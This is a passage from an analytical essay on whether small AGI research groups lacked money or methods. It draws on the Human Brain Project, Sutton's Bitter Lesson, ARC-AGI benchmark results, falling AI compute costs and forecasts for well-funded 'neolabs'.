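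But nobody simulated a whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told *Nature* that he saw only "bits of the brain." One of the project's detailed maps, of a region important for memory, has about 5 million neurons, or 0.006 percent of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

Pipa and colleagues write that research on how microscopic processes in the brain lead to behaviour is still at an early stage. A complete simulation of the brain needs this knowledge, and a larger budget would not have supplied it quickly. This is better evidence for a lack of methods than of money.

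The project was an imperfect test, though. Pipa and colleagues also say that simulating large models cell by cell takes more computing power than most researchers can get, so even this budget left some people short of money. The €607 million was divided among 155 institutions, an average of €3.9 million each over ten years. Much of it paid for atlases and medical research that were not meant to produce a thinking machine. The project therefore shows how a large, divided consortium used the money, and Wang or Thórisson might have used it very differently.

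### Sutton's argument about computing power

Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods which can use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. He gave four examples. In chess, Deep Blue's enormous searches beat methods that tried to program an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

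Sutton describes a common pattern in these cases, in which building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a method based on search or learning can use all of it.

Cyc illustrates the difference. If the price of computing halved every two years, a dollar bought about 740,000 times as much of it in 2023 as in 1984, when the project began. Cyc's staff could use faster computers to draw conclusions, but they still had to write most of the knowledge by hand, and that work did not speed up at anything like the same rate. Doubling Cyc's budget would have roughly doubled the number of facts. On Sutton's argument, money helps a project greatly only if its method can use the money for more learning or search.

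Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. Deep Blue's engineers used plenty of chess knowledge to score positions, and he acknowledges that modern vision networks still have some assumptions about images built in. All four examples are also separate tasks with an obvious measure of success. Large language models have since become a much broader example in his favour.

Even if Sutton is right, his argument doesn't identify which general method will work. A program that makes random changes to itself and keeps the best versions can use any amount of computing power and still might learn nothing useful in a thousand years. NARS and AERA are designed to learn from experience, so the argument gives much less reason to dismiss them than to dismiss Cyc.

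### Designs that nobody has tried at scale

Defenders of the small groups can argue that their designs have never had a fair test. Nobody has run NARS, AERA or OpenCog with anything close to the resources of a frontier lab. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Anthropic would take less than two days to spend as much as Cyc ever did, and about half an hour to spend the equivalent of the HUMANOBS grants.

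Small experiments can be misleading, because some methods work well only in large systems. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a network design that uses only some of its parts for each input, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A group that could afford only the small run would probably conclude that the design was hardly worth using. Neural networks had a similar history, since AlexNet's design was close to one from 1989.

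This defence applies equally well to every untested idea. A funder who accepted it would have to give billions of dollars to anyone whose system had failed on a small budget.

A group could make a stronger case by running the same system several times with increasing amounts of computing power, on tasks its programmers had not seen. Four runs costing $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million would cost $1.11 million in total, which Keen Technologies could afford. Scores of 10, 16, 22 and 28 would be a good reason to pay for a larger run. If the scores were 10, 11, 11 and 11, the group would probably need a better method before it needed more money. Scores might still jump in a fifth, larger run, but the group would have to explain why anyone should expect that.

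OpenAI had this kind of evidence early on, when its Dota program kept improving as the company added computing power. For NARS, the experiment would also require giving the system much more experience to learn from. Extra computing power would let it consider more of its beliefs before answering, but somebody would have to supply the observations on which those beliefs are based.

### Small teams and large companies on ARC-AGI

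Chollet's ARC-AGI tests allow a more direct comparison, because small teams and frontier labs attempt the same kinds of problem. A typical task in the first two versions shows the solver a few pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair might be black with several green outlines. In the second, the squares inside closed outlines have turned yellow, while those inside an outline with a gap are still black. The solver then has to colour a new grid correctly. Guessing is hopeless, because a 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers.

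People find these puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for AI and takes people longer, but at least two members of the public solved each of its tasks.

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montréal, published the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and working notes. At each of up to 16 steps, it compares the puzzle with the draft, updates the notes several times, and uses them to revise the draft. The network scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's R1, a language model nearly 100,000 times larger, scored about 16 percent and 1 percent.

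A good idea evidently made up for an enormous difference in size. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for ARC puzzles, Sudoku and mazes, and none of them could write text. R1 was not built for any of these puzzles.

Other small teams did well by using large companies' models. Two Nvidia employees won the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 by adapting a small language model released by Alibaba, which scored 24 percent. Poetiq, a company of six people, wrote software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and improve its answers. With this software, the model scored 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2, up from 31 percent without it, although each task cost about $30.

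Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. The frontier labs' models did very badly at this earlier in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize also ran a contest for open-source entries. It reports that Tufa Labs was leading at the end of June with The Duck, a small open-source language model that writes and runs Python code to analyse each game.

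The results changed sharply in September with GPT-6 Astra. Its score depended on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 62.7 percent with it, in a test that cost about $26,000. A second harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with that harness, for about $19,000.

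OpenAI had already found that these two features greatly improved scores. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With both features turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

This is encouraging for small groups because a harness is much cheaper to develop than a model. But the reasoning Astra preserves is hidden from outsiders, so a small group can use this feature only as far as OpenAI allows.

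The comparison leaves out most of the difference in cost, because the $26,000 paid for running Astra on the test but not for training it on 100,000 chips. The contest teams had a small, fixed amount of computing power, but several relied on models that other companies had spent a lot to train. Without those models, some of the small teams' scores would have been much lower.

The results are also weak evidence about the designs of small AGI groups. The successful contest entries used neural networks, mostly language models, so they don't show how NARS or AERA would have done with the same effort. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the AGI Society repeats this caution in its assessment.

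Within these limits, the evidence gives some support to both explanations. Small teams had ideas that worked, sometimes before the large companies did, but only a company with a huge budget got almost everything right on the hardest version.

### What a small group can afford now

Using an existing model has become very cheap. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A group that wanted to ask a model a million such questions, perhaps to collect common-sense knowledge for its own system, would have paid about $300,000 at the start of that period and about $400 at the end.

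These prices are for running models that somebody else has trained. Training a model of a given ability has also become cheaper, though more slowly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, if a model costs $600 million to train today, an equally good one would cost $100 million in a year and about $17 million in two. Keen's $20 million would then be enough for a model two years behind, provided the company knew the best current methods and spent almost nothing on anything else.

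Better methods have also mattered more than larger training runs in some recent progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). This loss measures how badly a language model predicts text before its developers train it further with reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index of general capability and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored only 137. The main difference was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on a large scale for o3.

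Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of the growth in capability over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. Ineffable Intelligence could pay for almost eight such runs with its first round of funding, while Keen could pay for a seventh of one.

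But Kaplan also says that computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic spends enough on computing and infrastructure in one quarter to pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Much of this spending must go on answering customers' questions, but the comparison suggests that the final training run is a small part of what a frontier lab pays for. A small group could skip many of the failed experiments by copying a successful recipe, but it would have to pay for them if it tried to invent its own.

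An equation can give a rough idea of how much this matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

A group with as many researchers as a frontier lab but a thousandth of the computing power would progress at about 4.5 percent of the lab's speed. To match the lab's speed without more computing power, it would need about 285 times as many researchers. Labour in this model includes work by AI, which is getting cheaper, but the frontier lab can use AI too.

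The exponents are guesses, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The model also treats research as testing a supply of similar ideas, so it can't represent a small group working on an idea the frontier lab would never try, which is what Oak Lab and most of the others say they are doing. Such a group doesn't have to be faster than the lab, but it still has to test its idea. If the benefits appear only in large systems, as in Davidson's example, a few million dollars may not be enough.

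### The neolabs' prospects

Neolabs have enough money for much larger experiments, but the forecasting company FutureSearch doubts, in *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, that most will catch up in time to matter. It asks how they can compete when even Google, Meta and xAI are struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It forecast when six neolabs would first have a frontier model, defined as one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index, or an unreleased model that independent experts consider equally good.

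| Neolab | Computing power at the end of 2028, in gigawatts | First frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 | April 2031 | 2027 to 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 | October 2031 | 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 | January 2032 | 2028 to 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 | October 2036 | 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 | January 2038 | 2029 to never |
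| AMI Labs | 0.028 | June 2039 | 2030 to never |

The single figures are medians. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading towards 10 gigawatts. FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious". It concludes that neolab investors must expect language models to stop improving and must not believe that AI will soon speed up its own development.

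That conclusion is too strong. An investor could think a neolab has only a 5 percent chance of finding a much better method and still consider it a good investment, because success would make the company worth far more than 20 times what she paid. She could also hope to sell it to a larger company, as DeepMind's investors did. FutureSearch's argument depends on something like the extremely fast AI progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario it helped produce the forecasts for. The ranges in the table are also very wide.

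Some neolabs don't accept the comparison with frontier labs. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, says that human-level AI will not be built on language models. David Silver, who wants Ineffable's systems to learn by trial and error, calls human data a fossil fuel. If they are right, spending less than OpenAI is no great disadvantage, because they don't intend to build the same kind of model. FutureSearch acknowledges that a ranking of text models would barely reflect success at AMI Labs, so the June 2039 date is partly a forecast of when AMI would succeed at something it isn't trying to do.

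Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, has raised about $8 billion for a staff of around 50, or about $160 million per person. FutureSearch interprets this as a bet that money and computing power work best when concentrated on a very small team.

Reflection AI and Thinking Machines have released language models that rank well below the leaders. Both companies use broadly similar methods to the frontier labs and have less money, so their lower rankings are expected and are weak evidence on whether unusual ideas need more funding. Ineffable and AMI are better tests because each has raised about $1 billion to pursue a different approach. If either builds a system that learns unfamiliar jobs better than the frontier labs' models, and with much less computing power, it will be much more plausible that earlier groups with similar ideas mainly lacked money. If they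 spend the money and produce only excellent game players or video simulators, a lack of workable methods will be the better explanation.
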